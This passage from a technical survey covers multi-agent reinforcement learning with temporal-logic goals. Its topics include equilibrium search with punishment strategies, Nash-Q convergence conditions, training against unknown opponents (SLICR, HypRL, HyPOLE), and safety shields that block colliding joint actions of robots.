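This arrangement relies on deterministic candidate policies. When a policy prescribes exactly one action, the other agents can recognise a deviation at once. If it chose between actions at random, they could not tell from a single action whether an agent had deviated. In the experiments, a car that tries to move stays put 5 per cent of the time, but this does not trigger punishment because the agents compare actions, not positions.

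### What the guarantee covers

HighNashSearch doesn't know the environment's probabilities, so it estimates them first. It visits every state it can reach, tries every joint action there K times and records where each one leads. It then solves the punishment games in the estimated model. For a chosen failure probability f, Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − f, any joint policy the algorithm returns is an ε-Nash equilibrium. The proof needs

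K ≥ (2 S² M² Q² H⁴ / δ²) log(2 S² A / f),

where S is the number of states, M the number of memory states in the candidate, Q the number of automaton states, A the number of joint actions and H the number of steps.

This number is enormous even for small games. With 100 states, two memory states, two automaton states, 16 joint actions, ten steps, δ = 0.01 and f = 0.05, K is about 500 trillion. The experiments used 1,000, which is usually enough to measure a probability of 0.95 to within about 0.014 but too few for the theorem to apply. The evidence that the learned policies were stable therefore comes from a separate test, which used Q-learning to search for profitable deviations.

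The estimation also requires a simulator that can restart from any state it has already reached, which is easy in software but impossible with cars on a road. Other algorithms work without such restarts but need somewhat more samples.

The guarantee applies only to policies that HighNashSearch returns. The algorithm may find nothing, or miss an equilibrium with higher welfare. Jothimurugan and colleagues give an example in which blue doesn't have to stay a car length ahead. Blue could then stop in the middle of the intersection until green and orange caught up, which would let three cars succeed at an equilibrium. No candidate includes this manoeuvre, because it helps cars other than blue and is not a goal in anyone's specification. HighNashSearch therefore returns an equilibrium in which only two cars succeed.

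### Results against two baselines

Jothimurugan and colleagues compared HighNashSearch with two alternatives. Nash value iteration estimates the same kind of model as HighNashSearch, then works backwards from the last step, picking the equilibrium with the highest welfare at each state. The other is Q-learning with reward machines, run separately for each agent. Each figure is an average over whichever of the ten runs finished within 24 hours. "Gain" is the largest improvement found by retraining one agent.

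| Specifications | HighNashSearch: welfare, gain | Nash value iteration: welfare, gain | Separate Q-learning: welfare, gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three cars, two against one | 0.33, 0.00 | 0.32, 0.00 | 0.18, 0.51 |
| Four cars, no car-length rule | 0.55, 0.01 | 0.04, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.20 |
| Four cars, main example | 0.49, 0.00 | 0.45, 0.00 | 0.11, 0.22 |
| Three cars, compatible goals | 0.90, 0.00 | 0.98, 0.00 | 0.23, 0.39 |
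| Five cars, two against three | 0.58, 0.00 | 0.05, 0.01 | No run finished |

Separate Q-learning produced policies with low welfare, and a single agent could still gain a great deal by changing its own policy. Nash value iteration found stable policies, but in two cases they satisfied almost none of the agents' goals. Nash value iteration did best where all the goals were compatible, though only four of its ten runs finished in that case.

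In another test, three agents drove along a single lane and had to reach the midpoint and the end in prescribed orders. All three could succeed, and they did with HighNashSearch. Nash value iteration chooses the best equilibrium at each step, which does not necessarily produce the best one for the whole run. In this test it found an equilibrium with a welfare of 0.00, from which no agent could gain by deviating.

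These comparisons cover small games with at most five agents, but they show that selecting an equilibrium can matter as much as finding one.

### One agent's threshold at an equilibrium

A designer may be responsible for only one agent and have no interest in the average over all of them. Adalat and colleagues study this case as rational synthesis, where the task is to find an equilibrium at which the chosen agent's satisfaction probability meets its threshold, even if the other agents miss theirs. They call an equilibrium jointly satisfying if every agent meets its threshold there.

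This is less demanding than guaranteeing a formula against everything the other agents might do. Robot A can't guarantee that it will cross the corridor, because B could park in the middle until the episode ends. But if B's own specification is to cross without a collision, B does better by driving on. The two orderly crossings, with A first or B first, are both equilibria in which A succeeds.

The idea goes back to *Rational Synthesis* (2009), in which Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig assume that the designer can suggest a strategy to each agent and that rational agents follow strategies they have no incentive to leave. *Non-cooperative rational synthesis problem for probabilistic strategies* (2024) calls this cooperative version optimistic, since a system may rarely have a chance to make suggestions to its environment. In the stricter, non-cooperative version, the designer fixes one agent's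 strategy, and that agent must do well at every equilibrium among the others. *The Complexity of Concurrent Rational Synthesis* (2017) studies the stricter problem for agents that act simultaneously, as they do in a Markov game.

Suppose A has a threshold of 0.9 and each robot must choose whether to go or wait without seeing the other's move. Either orderly crossing solves the cooperative version, even though A succeeds only half the time at the coin-tossing equilibrium. A can solve the non-cooperative version by committing to drive in at once. B can then succeed only by waiting, so A always crosses. If B had no specification of its own, it would lose nothing by driving in too, and A could not rely on B to wait.

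Adalat and colleagues' definition requires only that one suitable equilibrium exist, so it is optimistic in the same way as the cooperative version. Their learning algorithms produce policies for all the agents together, so someone who deploys only one of those policies among unfamiliar agents cannot be sure that the others will play the same equilibrium.

### The Nash-Q theorem

Most of the algorithms that Adalat and colleagues tested, including independent PPO and independent Q-learning, have no general guarantee of reaching an equilibrium. They prove one for Nash-Q learning, which Hu and Wellman published in 2003. Nash-Q stores a list of values, one per agent, for each product state x and joint action a. At any state, these lists form the payoff table of a one-step game. The algorithm computes a Nash equilibrium of that game, and V(x) is the list of values it gives the agents. After a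 transition from x to x′, the update is

Q(x, a) ← (1 − α) Q(x, a) + α V(x′).

If the episode ends at x′, V(x′) is the terminal reward. The product state includes the time, so values can converge for the last step first, then for the step before it, and so on back to the start.

The theorem requires a rule, called a selector, that picks one equilibrium whenever a one-step game has several. It assumes that starting values lie between 0 and 1, samples are drawn from the game's true probabilities, step sizes are suitable, and every reachable state and joint action is updated infinitely often. The selected values must also be continuous at the game's limiting payoffs, so a small change in the estimates can cause only a small change in V. Under these conditions, the stored values and the agents' satisfaction probabilities converge with probability 1, and exploitability falls to zero. For the action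 probabilities to converge as well, the selected strategies must also be continuous at those payoffs.

The condition matters because sampling noise can switch the choice between tied equilibria. Suppose the agents reach a state with two good equilibria, one giving them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 and the other 0.3 and 0.9. The selector in the experiments picks the equilibrium with the highest total and breaks ties by the higher minimum. Here the totals and the minimums are equal, so noise of 0.001 can switch the choice and move agent 1's value from 0.9 to 0.3.

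At the previous step, agent 1 may then average its values under the two equilibria and estimate this state's value at about 0.6, which neither equilibrium gives. It would then decline a safe exit worth 0.5. But if the selector settles on the equilibrium that gives agent 1 only 0.3, agent 1 could gain 0.2 by taking the exit, so the joint policy is not close to an equilibrium.

The condition holds if each agent gets the same value in every equilibrium of the limiting one-step game, as in a two-player zero-sum game. In other games, the designer can't check it in advance, because it depends on payoffs the agents haven't learned yet.

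Convergence doesn't ensure that any agent meets a threshold either. Like Almanac's weighted sum, the selector ranks an equilibrium that gives two agents values of 0.95 and 0.35 above one that gives both 0.6. With thresholds of 0.5, only the second equilibrium would satisfy both agents.

The only task that Nash-Q finished within 96 hours was the Stag Hunt, which has just two players with two actions each. The theorem covers Nash-Q, which was too slow for most of the paper's games, but not the algorithms that did finish.

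### Threats that agents may not carry out

The punishments in HighNashSearch minimise the deviator's success without regard to the punishers' own success. If green drives up early, blue can stop in front of it for the rest of the episode, but then blue never crosses either. Once green has deviated, blue might do better to drive on. If green's designer expects blue to drive on, the threat will not deter green.

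Game theorists exclude such empty threats with subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires the strategies to form an equilibrium after any history, including one with a deviation. The equilibrium in the Nash-Q theorem has this property, but those that HighNashSearch returns might not. However, requiring subgame perfection also rules out any cooperative outcome that only an empty threat could sustain.

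How serious the objection is depends on who controls the agents and whether they keep learning. If one designer installs the punishment strategies and then stops all learning, blue will carry out its threat because its program contains no other response. If the cars have different owners or keep learning, blue's policy may change as soon as punishing makes blue worse off.

Even a reliable threat can be dangerous, because the punishment game does not rule out ramming. Every car's specification forbids crashes, so the other cars can make green fail by crashing into it. The cars can also punish by mistake. If they misread one action in 1,000, and a run contains 80 actions, they will punish an innocent car in about 8 per cent of runs. They then have no way to return to the plan, whereas the price wars between Q-learning firms usually ended within a few periods.

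The test also covers only deviations by one agent at a time, so two cars that change their plans together may still gain. It treats the punishers as a single player, but if the best punishment is random, three punishers may need a shared random signal to carry it out.

### More agents

HighNashSearch used 1.9 million simulation steps for three cars in conflict, 12.6 million for four and 62 million for five. For n agents with specifications of length k, the number of edge policies it trains is at most a multiple of (k² + 1)ⁿ. For k = 3, this expression is 1,000 with three agents, 100,000 with five and 10 billion with ten. The search stops at the first candidate that passes, so it takes longest when no equilibrium has high welfare.

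Nash-Q has a similar difficulty at every state. With four agents and eight actions each, a one-step game has 4,096 joint actions and 16,384 values. The algorithm has to find an equilibrium of such a game after almost every step, and no one knows an efficient general method for that.

### Checking equilibria in a known model

If the designer has a complete model of the game, no learning is needed. Rational verification uses the model and every agent's goal to check whether a property holds at some equilibrium, or at every one. *Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games* (2023) motivates this with systems that may have to work alongside autonomous robots or human users, where the property needs to hold only when those robots or users act rationally to pursue their own objectives.

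*Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020) presents EVE, a program that performs this check. The user supplies a model, an LTL goal for each agent and an LTL claim. EVE reports whether the claim holds on some or all of the runs that Nash equilibrium strategies could produce. It can also determine whether an equilibrium exists and construct the strategies. In the corridor race, where each robot has to cross first, the claim "no collision" is true of some equilibria but not all, because it holds when A goes and B waits but fails when both drive in.

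*On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (2022) also uses punishment, for agents that each maximise a long-run average reward. It first computes zᵢ, the average to which the others can hold agent i, and removes the moves from which some agent could gain by deviating. It then searches for a path that satisfies the claim and gives every agent i an average of at least zᵢ. This problem is PSPACE-complete, so it can be solved with polynomial memory, but known methods can take exponential time. With LTL goals, the running time can be doubly exponential. *Rational Synthesis* shows that designing strategies for rational agents has no higher computational complexity than traditional synthesis, which has to succeed against any behaviour.

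With a model, the designer can also discover that a threshold is impossible, as Adalat and colleagues did for the guard in their pursuit game. If a learning algorithm misses the threshold, the designer cannot tell whether it needed more training. PRISM-games, an extension of the PRISM model checker, can compute subgame-perfect equilibria with the highest social welfare, which avoids empty threats, but it also needs the transition probabilities. HighNashSearch instead learns a model from samples and then solves the punishment games in that model, so any error in the estimated probabilities carries over into its result.

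## Training against opponents whose strategies are unknown

Another party's robot may not follow the equilibrium that a designer trained for. It may pursue a goal nobody anticipated, or it may malfunction. The designer can prepare for this by training an agent against the worst possible opponent, or against many different opponents so that it learns to respond to each.

### The worst case

Let p(π, σ) be the probability that robot A meets its specification when A follows policy π and its opponent follows σ. Worst-case training looks for the policy that achieves

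max over π of min over σ of p(π, σ).

When the opponent's strategy is unknown, training can treat the situation as a two-player zero-sum game in which the opponent's only aim is to make agent A fail. If the resulting probability of success is 0.7, A succeeds with at least that probability against any opponent in the game, rational or not. Several opponents count as one player, as in the punishment games.

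*Learning Optimal Strategies for Temporal Tasks in Stochastic Games* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for learning such policies for LTL specifications in turn-based games, where only one player moves at a time. An earlier paper, *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020), addresses the same problem. "Model-free" means the algorithm learns from sampled moves without first estimating the environment's probabilities.

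The problem is easier in a turn-based game with a time limit, because the algorithm can use the same update as Nash-Q without computing an equilibrium at each state. The value V(x′) of the next state is its highest stored value if A moves next and its lowest if the opponent does. Neither player gains by choosing at random, because each sees what the other has done before moving. If both act at once, like the pursuer and evader at the two doors, the best policy may be random, and the algorithm has to solve a small zero-sum game at every state.

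The guarantee applies to the finished policy and does not limit how long it takes to find one. If the opponent has only one action, A faces an ordinary single-agent problem, so Yang and colleagues' impossibility result for formulas such as F p also applies to games.

Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2024) extend learning to groups of agents in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Alternating-Time Logic*. They use a probabilistic version of the logic in which a designer can write

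⟨⟨A, B⟩⟩ P≥0.9 [¬c U d].

This means A and B have a joint strategy that satisfies ¬c U d with probability at least 0.9, whatever the other agents do. According to Rafieioskouei and colleagues, the method assumes that agents observe the full state, and it allows only one such strategic operator, at the front of the formula. A designer therefore can't use it to specify how one agent's strategy should depend on another's.

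Worst-case training can also give an agent no signal to learn from. B could block the corridor for the whole episode, so A's worst-case probability of crossing is 0 under every policy. A policy that never leaves the bay therefore scores as well as any other, and A has no incentive to set off even if the actual B would give way.

### One strategy for all opponents, or one for each

Strategy logic lets a formula refer to strategies directly. In this logic, ∃y means "there is a strategy y", ∀x means "for every strategy x", and (ship, y) assigns strategy y to the ship. Rafieioskouei and colleagues use it in SLICR, their method for training against varied opponents, and explain it with a ship and a pirate on this grid:

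| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | g | h (ship's goal) | i |
| Centre | d | e (pirate starts) | f |
| Bottom | a | b (ship starts) | c |

Neither vessel can move directly between e and b or between e and h, so the ship has to go round the left side or the right side, in four moves either way. Each vessel sees only its own cell. The ship's specification is G ¬caught ∧ F home, where "caught" means that both are in the same cell and "home" that the ship is at h. Call this ψ, and compare two statements:

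- ∃y ∀x (ship, y) (pirate, x) ψ: one ship strategy works against every pirate strategy.
- ∀x ∃y (pirate, x) (ship, y) ψ: for every pirate strategy, some ship strategy works.

Suppose the pirate has two strategies, to wait at d or to wait at f.

| | Pirate waits at d | Pirate waits at f |
|---|---|---|
| Ship goes left | Caught | Home |
| Ship goes right | Home | Caught |

The first statement is false because neither row has the ship getting home in every column. The second is true because every column has at least one "home". The order of the quantifiers determines who commits first. If ∃y comes first, the ship fixes its route before the pirate chooses an ambush, whereas if ∀x comes first, the ship chooses its route to suit the ambush.

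A true ∀∃ statement does not mean that the ship can learn to succeed. The ship can't see the pirate, so it doesn't know which ambush it faces until it is too late. If it always takes the same route, its worst-case probability of getting home is 0. The best it can do is choose a route by coin toss, which gives a probability of 0.5 against either ambush. If it knew where the pirate was waiting, the probability would be 1.

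The second statement also depends on what the pirate can do. If the pirate can sail on to h and stay there, it arrives at step 3, before the ship can, and both statements are false.

Rafieioskouei and colleagues consider four pirate strategies. One sweeps down the right side, one waits at d, and two stay in the centre. Their first response function sends the ship left against the pirate at d, which fails, but it succeeds against the other three and scores 0.75. Sending the ship right against that pirate raises the score to 1. However, going right works against all four pirates. The ship and the sweeping pirate swap places between c and f, which the formula permits because they are never in the same cell at the same step. A single strategy is therefore enough for this set, and the order of the quantifiers makes no difference.

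### Turning "there exists" into a function

A Skolem function replaces "there exists" in a logical statement with a rule for choosing. *HYPOLE* (Rafieioskouei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the statement that for every integer x there is a larger integer y, where the function y = x + 1 supplies one. An algorithm can try to learn such a rule. The same research group used this idea for teams before applying it to opponents.

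Their team methods, HypRL and HyPOLE, use hyperproperties, which are requirements on a set of runs instead of on each run. For example, a designer who wants fairness in the corridor might require that for every run in which one robot crosses first, there is another run in which the other robot does. If A always goes first, every run can satisfy F a ∧ F b ∧ G ¬c, but the set of runs is unfair. This requirement is weak, though. The other order only has to be possible, so a joint policy that lets B go first once in a million runs satisfies it.

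HyperLTL extends LTL with quantifiers over runs, so this requirement has the form ∀τ ∃τ′. *HYPRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) assigns each run variable to a different agent. In its main example, a firefighter and a medic start in cell a of the same three-by-three grid. There are fires in cells c, f and i, and victims in f and g. The firefighter must visit every fire and the medic every victim. They must always stay within two cells of each other, counting horizontal and vertical moves, and the medic may not enter a burning cell before the firefighter has been there.

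HyPOLE uses a simpler version to show what the quantifiers change. The two agents only need to stay in range until the firefighter reaches i, and each has two possible runs:

| | Medic visits d, g, d, d | Medic visits b, e, f, i |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighter visits b, c, f, i | Out of range at step 2 | In range |
| Firefighter visits b, e, h, i | In range | In range |

A ∀∀ formula requires the agents to stay in range for every pair of runs, and they do for three of the four pairs, so the score is 0.75. The ∀∃ formula only requires a suitable medic run for each firefighter run, so its score is 1. If both agents picked their runs independently by a fair coin toss, they would still lose contact a quarter of the time, so the higher score is useful only if the medic learns to choose the right run.

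HypRL gives the medic's policy the firefighter's path so far as an input and trains both policies together, with the robustness score of their combined runs as the reward. The learned function is weaker than the one in the logical formula, which may depend on the firefighter's entire run, including future moves. "For every run" covers only the runs that the firefighter's own learned policy produces, so the method helps teammates coordinate but does not protect them against agents they did not train with.

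On the three-by-three grid, agents trained with PPO and hand-written rewards took an average of 787 steps to rescue the victims, while agents trained with HypRL took 144. On a five-by-five grid, the PPO agents had not rescued them within 10,000 steps, while the HypRL agents took about 8,060. These are large improvements, but the HypRL agents' plans were still far from good. If the three-by-three test used the layout above, the medic could have reached both victims in five steps.

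Hsu and colleagues also tested HypRL on four maps where two agents had to reach their goals without colliding. On one map, HypRL roughly halved the number of steps without causing any collisions, and on another it made little difference. On the other two, it was about three times as fast as the underlying learning algorithm but led to slightly more collisions, even though its formula prohibited the agents from ever sharing a cell. A shield, which blocks unsafe actions, prevented collisions on all four maps.

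HyPOLE removes HypRL's need for central control and a full view of the environment. A separate network learns to predict the other agents' paths from the medic's own observations. During training, the algorithm can compare these predictions with the real paths. After training, each agent uses only what it sees.

In StarCraft's corridor scenario, QMIX won about 60 per cent of battles with HyPOLE's formula and under 5 per cent with the usual reward. The formula encouraged the agents to hold a narrow passage and fight from there, so much of the gain may come from the designer's knowledge of tactics. Independent PPO had reached 80 per cent on this map without a formula, although the experiments are not directly comparable. In another scenario, changing the healing unit's quantifier from ∀ to ∃ improved the results of both QMIX and VDN, which suggests that the dependency this change introduces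 can itself help.

These gains also depend on a complete formula. When Rafieioskouei and colleagues removed the part of one HyPOLE formula that encouraged agents to shoot, the team won almost no battles.

### How SLICR trains responses

In HypRL, the firefighter is a teammate whose policy the algorithm also trains. In SLICR, the strategies after ∀ belong to opponents, and the algorithm learns only the responses. It does so by collecting N opponent strategies and looking for a response function f that maximises

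(1/N) Σ p(f(x), x),

where x ranges over the collected strategies and p is the satisfaction probability.

This average is weaker than the "for every" in the formula. With ten opponents, a policy that wins 90 per cent of the time against each scores 0.9, and so does one that always beats nine and always loses to the tenth. SLICR uses the same average for ∃∀ formulas, so even a formula that requires one strategy for all opponents gives no worst-case guarantee.

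At every step, SLICR rewards the controlled agents with the robustness score of the run so far. This changes the meaning of formulas such as G F p, which over a finite run depends only on the last step. Because the score is computed at every step, the agents earn a reward each time p is true and learn to make it true repeatedly. The proof that this reward leads to the highest satisfaction probability assumes that ranking policies by reward gives the same order as ranking them by satisfaction probability. That assumption can fail because, as with signal temporal logic, the policy with the highest average robustness is not always the one that satisfies its formula most often.

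**Opponent model.** A recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps, takes in the agent's own observations and past actions and summarises them in 32 numbers. During training, other networks use this summary to reconstruct the opponents' current observations and actions and to predict their next five actions. The errors are used to train the recurrent network to keep information that reveals the opponents' strategies. After training, the agent needs only the summary and its own history.

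SLICR's main theorem assumes that the summary identifies the opponents' strategies without loss of information. Rafieioskouei and colleagues acknowledge that this may be hard, because different strategies can look identical to an agent with a limited view. The ship is an extreme case because it would need to know where the pirate was waiting but never sees the pirate.

Some collected opponents choose actions uniformly at random, whatever they observe. Experience with them can mislead a learner, so SLICR first trains a classifier to recognise them, then excludes that experience from training. In the predator-prey test, the classifier learned from ten random teams and ten purposeful ones. The paper calls this filter a shield, but it does not block any actions. The filter also narrows the paper's claim, because the agents no longer prepare for random opponents, which they may still meet after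 training. The definition of a random opponent does not cover a faulty one that repeats the same mistake.

Each controlled agent uses a response policy to choose its actions from its own history and summary, without communicating with its teammates. In one version of the StarCraft tests, each unit has its own policy network, trained with independent PPO.

SLICR accepts formulas in which the quantifiers change type at most once, so ∀∃ and ∃∀ are allowed but ∀∃∀ is not. One change is enough to say that a Nash equilibrium exists, because this means that some joint policy withstands every deviation. SLICR cannot express the requirement that, for every strategy of one pirate, the ship has a response that works against every strategy of a second pirate, because this takes two changes.

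### What SLICR's tests show

The tests used three simulated environments and ten random seeds. In predator-prey, the learner is the prey, and its specification requires contact with exactly one of three predators at a time. In Google Research Football, an attacker starts near midfield and must score against five defenders and a goalkeeper. It sees opponents only when they are nearby. In the StarCraft battles, a small team must eliminate another team whose strategies come from other learning algorithms or, on one map, partly from the game's built-in program.

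The baseline was LIAM, an earlier method that also models opponents from an agent's own observations but learns from conventional rewards. The table gives SLICR's largest reported advantage over LIAM, in goals per 100 episodes for football and percentage points of win rate for StarCraft. "Familiar" opponents took part in training, and "new" ones did not.

| Test | Familiar opponents | New opponents |
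|---|---|---|
| Football, all defenders behind the attacker | 30 | 20 |
| Football, two defenders ahead | 30 | 35 |
| Football, four defenders ahead | 10 | 10 |
| StarCraft, three marines a side | 25 | 15 |
| StarCraft, two stalkers and three zealots a side | 30 | 20 |
| StarCraft, three stalkers against three zealots | 60 | 90 |

In predator-prey, SLICR made up to 400 more single-predator contacts per 100 episodes against familiar predators and 200 more against new ones. The paper's headline claim of an improvement of "up to 90%" is a difference in percentage points from the most favourable test, not a typical gain. It comes from the last cell of the table, for a map on which SLICR won about 90 per cent of battles against new opponents and LIAM won almost none. With a separate policy for each unit, the difference on the same map was 70 points.

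Part of the advantage comes from the formula rather than from how SLICR models opponents. When trained with conventional rewards on that map, SLICR had a win rate up to 35 points lower against new opponents. But in the football test with all defenders behind the attacker, conventional rewards did better against new opponents for most of training. The football formulas also list ten checkpoints on the way to the goal, so they include guidance on how to score as well as the requirement to score.

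The researchers also compared SLICR's adaptive ∀∃ version with an ∃∀ version that learns a single strategy without an opponent model. The scores are medians for contacts, goals and win percentages:

| Test | Adaptive, familiar | Adaptive, new | Single strategy, familiar | Single strategy, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey | 2,765 | 2,749 | 2,239 | 2,369 |
| Football, defenders behind | 47 | 37 | 12 | 14 |
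| Football, two defenders ahead | 40 | 44 | 24 | 12 |
| Three marines a side | 99 | 89 | 96 | 87 |
| Two stalkers and three zealots a side | 98 | 98 | 98 | 92 |
| Three stalkers against three zealots | 100 | 86 | 98 | 87 |

Adapting matters greatly in football but very little in the StarCraft battles, where one strategy beats almost every opponent. The adaptive networks are 1.4 to 2.3 times as large, which could explain some of the difference.

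The filter had a measurable effect in predator-prey. When half the training opponents were random, it added about 100 single-predator contacts on average.

The new opponents were fairly similar to the familiar ones. In football, they were trained with MAPPO instead of independent PPO and included one additional defensive style. With two defenders ahead, SLICR scored slightly more often against them than against the familiar teams. All the opponents had fixed strategies, and none had trained specifically to beat SLICR's finished policy. The results are good evidence that SLICR can handle variations on familiar opponents, but they don't show much about how it would perform against an opponent that looks for its weaknesses.

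### Choosing between caution and adaptation

Suppose robot A can use the corridor or take a long detour, on which it succeeds 70 per cent of the time whatever B does. In the corridor it succeeds 95 per cent of the time if B gives way and 20 per cent if B blocks it. These are the satisfaction probabilities for three policies, with the last column assuming that 90 per cent of opponents give way:

| A's policy | B gives way | B blocks | Worst of the two | Average |
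|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the detour | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Always use the corridor | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.875 |
| Recognise B's type, then choose | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.925 |

Worst-case training finds a policy that succeeds with a probability of at least 0.70, which may be to take the detour every time. Training one strategy against the whole population favours the corridor, which is the better choice as long as fewer than a third of opponents block. An adaptive policy looks best if A can recognise B's type before it has to choose. But against a new opponent that starts to give way and then blocks, the adaptive policy's probability of success would fall to 0.20, while the detour's would still be 0.70.

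The choice therefore depends on how well the collected opponents represent those the robot will meet, and on whether the opponents it meets gain by deceiving it. A delivery robot among other delivery robots can probably rely on a varied sample. A guard robot facing intruders who study its behaviour has more reason to prepare for the worst case.

A designer can also use different opponents for different parts of the specification. A robot can often guarantee "never collide" by its own actions, so it makes sense to require this against every opponent. It usually can't guarantee "eventually cross" without some cooperation, and training that part against a realistic population gives it an incentive to leave its bay.

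## Blocking unsafe joint actions during training

A robot trained to satisfy G ¬c ("never collide") has to collide to learn about collisions, because the reward changes only after the violation. Alechina and Logan point out that a learning agent tries every possible action, including unsafe ones, which is fine in simulation but not in reality. Even good policies remain unsafe while the agents explore. Suppose the corridor robots have learned to stop when they meet in neighbouring cells, but each still picks one of its three moves at random 5 per cent of the time. They will collide on about 3 per cent of the steps they spend in neighbouring cells.

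A larger penalty is not enough to prevent unsafe actions. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) raised the collision penalty for independent Q-learners on four grid maps. The agents still collided and took longer routes, and on two maps they stopped pursuing their targets.

A shield checks each action before it takes effect and blocks any that could lead to a violation. If the shield's model of the environment is right, the protection starts with the first training step and does not depend on how well the agents have learned.

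### Solving the safety game

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) build a shield from an abstract model of the environment and a safety formula, which they translate into an automaton. The model can leave out details irrelevant to safety, but it must include every behaviour that could really happen.

Together they form a safety game. The agents choose a joint action, and the environment then chooses any possible outcome, however unlikely. Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe how to solve it by working backwards:

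1. Mark every state that violates the formula as dangerous.
2. Mark every state from which the environment can force a move to a dangerous state, whatever the agents do.
3. Repeat step 2 until it marks nothing new.

The unmarked states form the winning region, from which the agents can always avoid a violation. The shield allows a joint action only if every possible outcome stays in this region. The calculation takes time proportional to the size of the game.

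For the corridor, the model needs little more than the distance between the robots, as in a similar six-cell example by ElSayed-Aly and colleagues. Robots in neighbouring cells are at distance 1, and they collide if they enter the same cell or try to swap places. When they face each other inside the corridor, the shield removes these joint actions, with A's move first:

| Distance | Joint actions removed | Joint actions left |
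|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | None | 9 |
| 2 | (forward, forward) | 8 |
| 1 | (forward, forward), (forward, stay), (stay, forward) | 6 |

At distance 1 the pair (forward, back) is still allowed, so A can follow B as B backs out. The bays are open, so A may also drive into a bay where B is waiting.

In this game the only dangerous states are collisions, because the robots can always avoid one by staying put. The shield must look further ahead when robots can't stop at once. For example, if a moving robot rolls one more cell after it brakes, two robots moving towards each other at distance 2 will collide whatever they do. The shield must therefore make both brake at distance 3, although a collision is still two steps away.

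A shield can intervene before or after an agent chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions, and there are versions of PPO and deep Q-learning that can use this list directly. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the action if it is unsafe. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues use a post-shield that changes the actions of as few agents as possible and penalises the agents it corrects. For example, if B drives towards a stationary A at distance 1, the shield makes B stay and deducts a point from B's reward.

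### Central and factored shields

A central shield needs to know every agent's state and intended action before any of them moves. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested one with CQ-learning, in which agents learn independently except where the algorithm detects conflicts. They trained two agents for 1,000 episodes on each map and repeated this ten times. These are the average results afterwards:

| Map | Collisions, no shield | Steps to target, no shield | Steps, central shield | Steps, factored shields |
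|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 0.4 | 8.7 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| Pentagon | 0.2 | 11.0 | 12.1 | 13.2 |
| MIT | 0.9 | 42.9 | 28.4 | 30.0 |
| SUNY | 0.3 | 14.0 | 12.0 | 14.0 |

Neither kind of shield allowed any collisions, and the central shield also shortened the routes on three of the four maps. But the computation needed to build a central shield grows exponentially with the number of agents, and the researchers could not build one for more than two agents on these maps.

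Factored shields divide the map instead. In these tests each shield covered a block of three by three cells and checked only the agents inside it. An agent can cross a border only if the shields on both sides allow it, and otherwise stays where it is. This can delay agents, and the designer has to choose the blocks by hand.

The method scaled to four agents in two navigation tasks. For these, the researchers used MADDPG, a neural-network algorithm that learns from all the agents' actions during training. Across 20,000 training episodes, unshielded agents collided about 207 times in the first task and 14,419 times in the second, while shielded agents never collided. In the second task, the unshielded agents earned higher rewards despite the collisions, so the collision penalty of 1 was evidently too small to reflect what the designers wanted.

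Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) argue in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* that factoring a shield saves little computation unless few agents interact at a time. Dynamic shields, which merge when agents come close to each other, reduce communication. But the paper notes that they don't guarantee safety indefinitely, because they look only a fixed number of steps ahead.

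### Shields without communication

If the robots can't communicate, each needs its own list of allowed actions, and every combination of actions from the two lists must be safe. At distance 2 in the corridor, either robot may advance as long as the other does not. Separate lists can't express this rule, because both would have to include "forward", and then both robots could advance at once.

In *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis split a central shield into one for each agent. For each situation, their algorithm picks one safe joint action and then tries to add more actions for each agent in turn. It adds an action only if every resulting combination is safe and every agent can still work out the central shield's next state from what it observes.

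Suppose the robots are at distance 2, and the algorithm starts with both staying and considers A's actions first. It allows A all three actions, then rejects "forward" for B. This keeps six of the eight safe joint actions and gives A right of way.

The starting choice matters more at distance 1. If the algorithm starts with (stay, stay), each robot may only stay or back up. If it starts with (forward, back), A may make any move and B must back out, so A can get through. Both choices are safe, but only the second prevents a standoff.

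Melcer and colleagues tested the method on the same four maps. On average, the central shield allowed 23.3 of the 25 joint actions and the decentralised one allowed 22.1. Returns were similar with either shield and with none. After 2.5 million training steps, unshielded agents had few or no collisions on most maps, although on one they still had about 12 in 100 test episodes. The shields helped most during training, where Melcer (2024) reports thousands of collisions without a shield and none with one.

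The shields helped more in a task where agents had momentum but could observe only their relative positions. With random starting positions, unshielded agents violated the safety rule about 116 times in 100 test episodes and had an average return of 33. Agents with decentralised shields never violated it and had an average return of 81. The shields could infer speed from successive positions, which the agents could not do because they had no memory.

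Splitting a shield takes time proportional to its size, but the method requires computing the central shield first, so it doesn't avoid the exponential growth. The shield for two agents on the grid maps had 71,130 states before the researchers removed duplicates and unreachable states. The method also requires all the agents to observe the same safety information. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024) tried to remove this restriction in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*.

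### Promises between agents

A designer could avoid the central shield by making each robot safe against anything the other might do. In the corridor, neither robot could then ever cross. When A is two cells from B's bay, it can't advance, because B might enter the cell between them at the same moment. B is blocked in the same way if A waits in its own bay.

The robots can cross if each guarantees something about its own behaviour. B guarantees that it will stay in its bay until it has detected A leaving the corridor, and A guarantees that it will not go back in. Each robot can meet its guarantee whatever the other does, and the two guarantees together rule out a collision.

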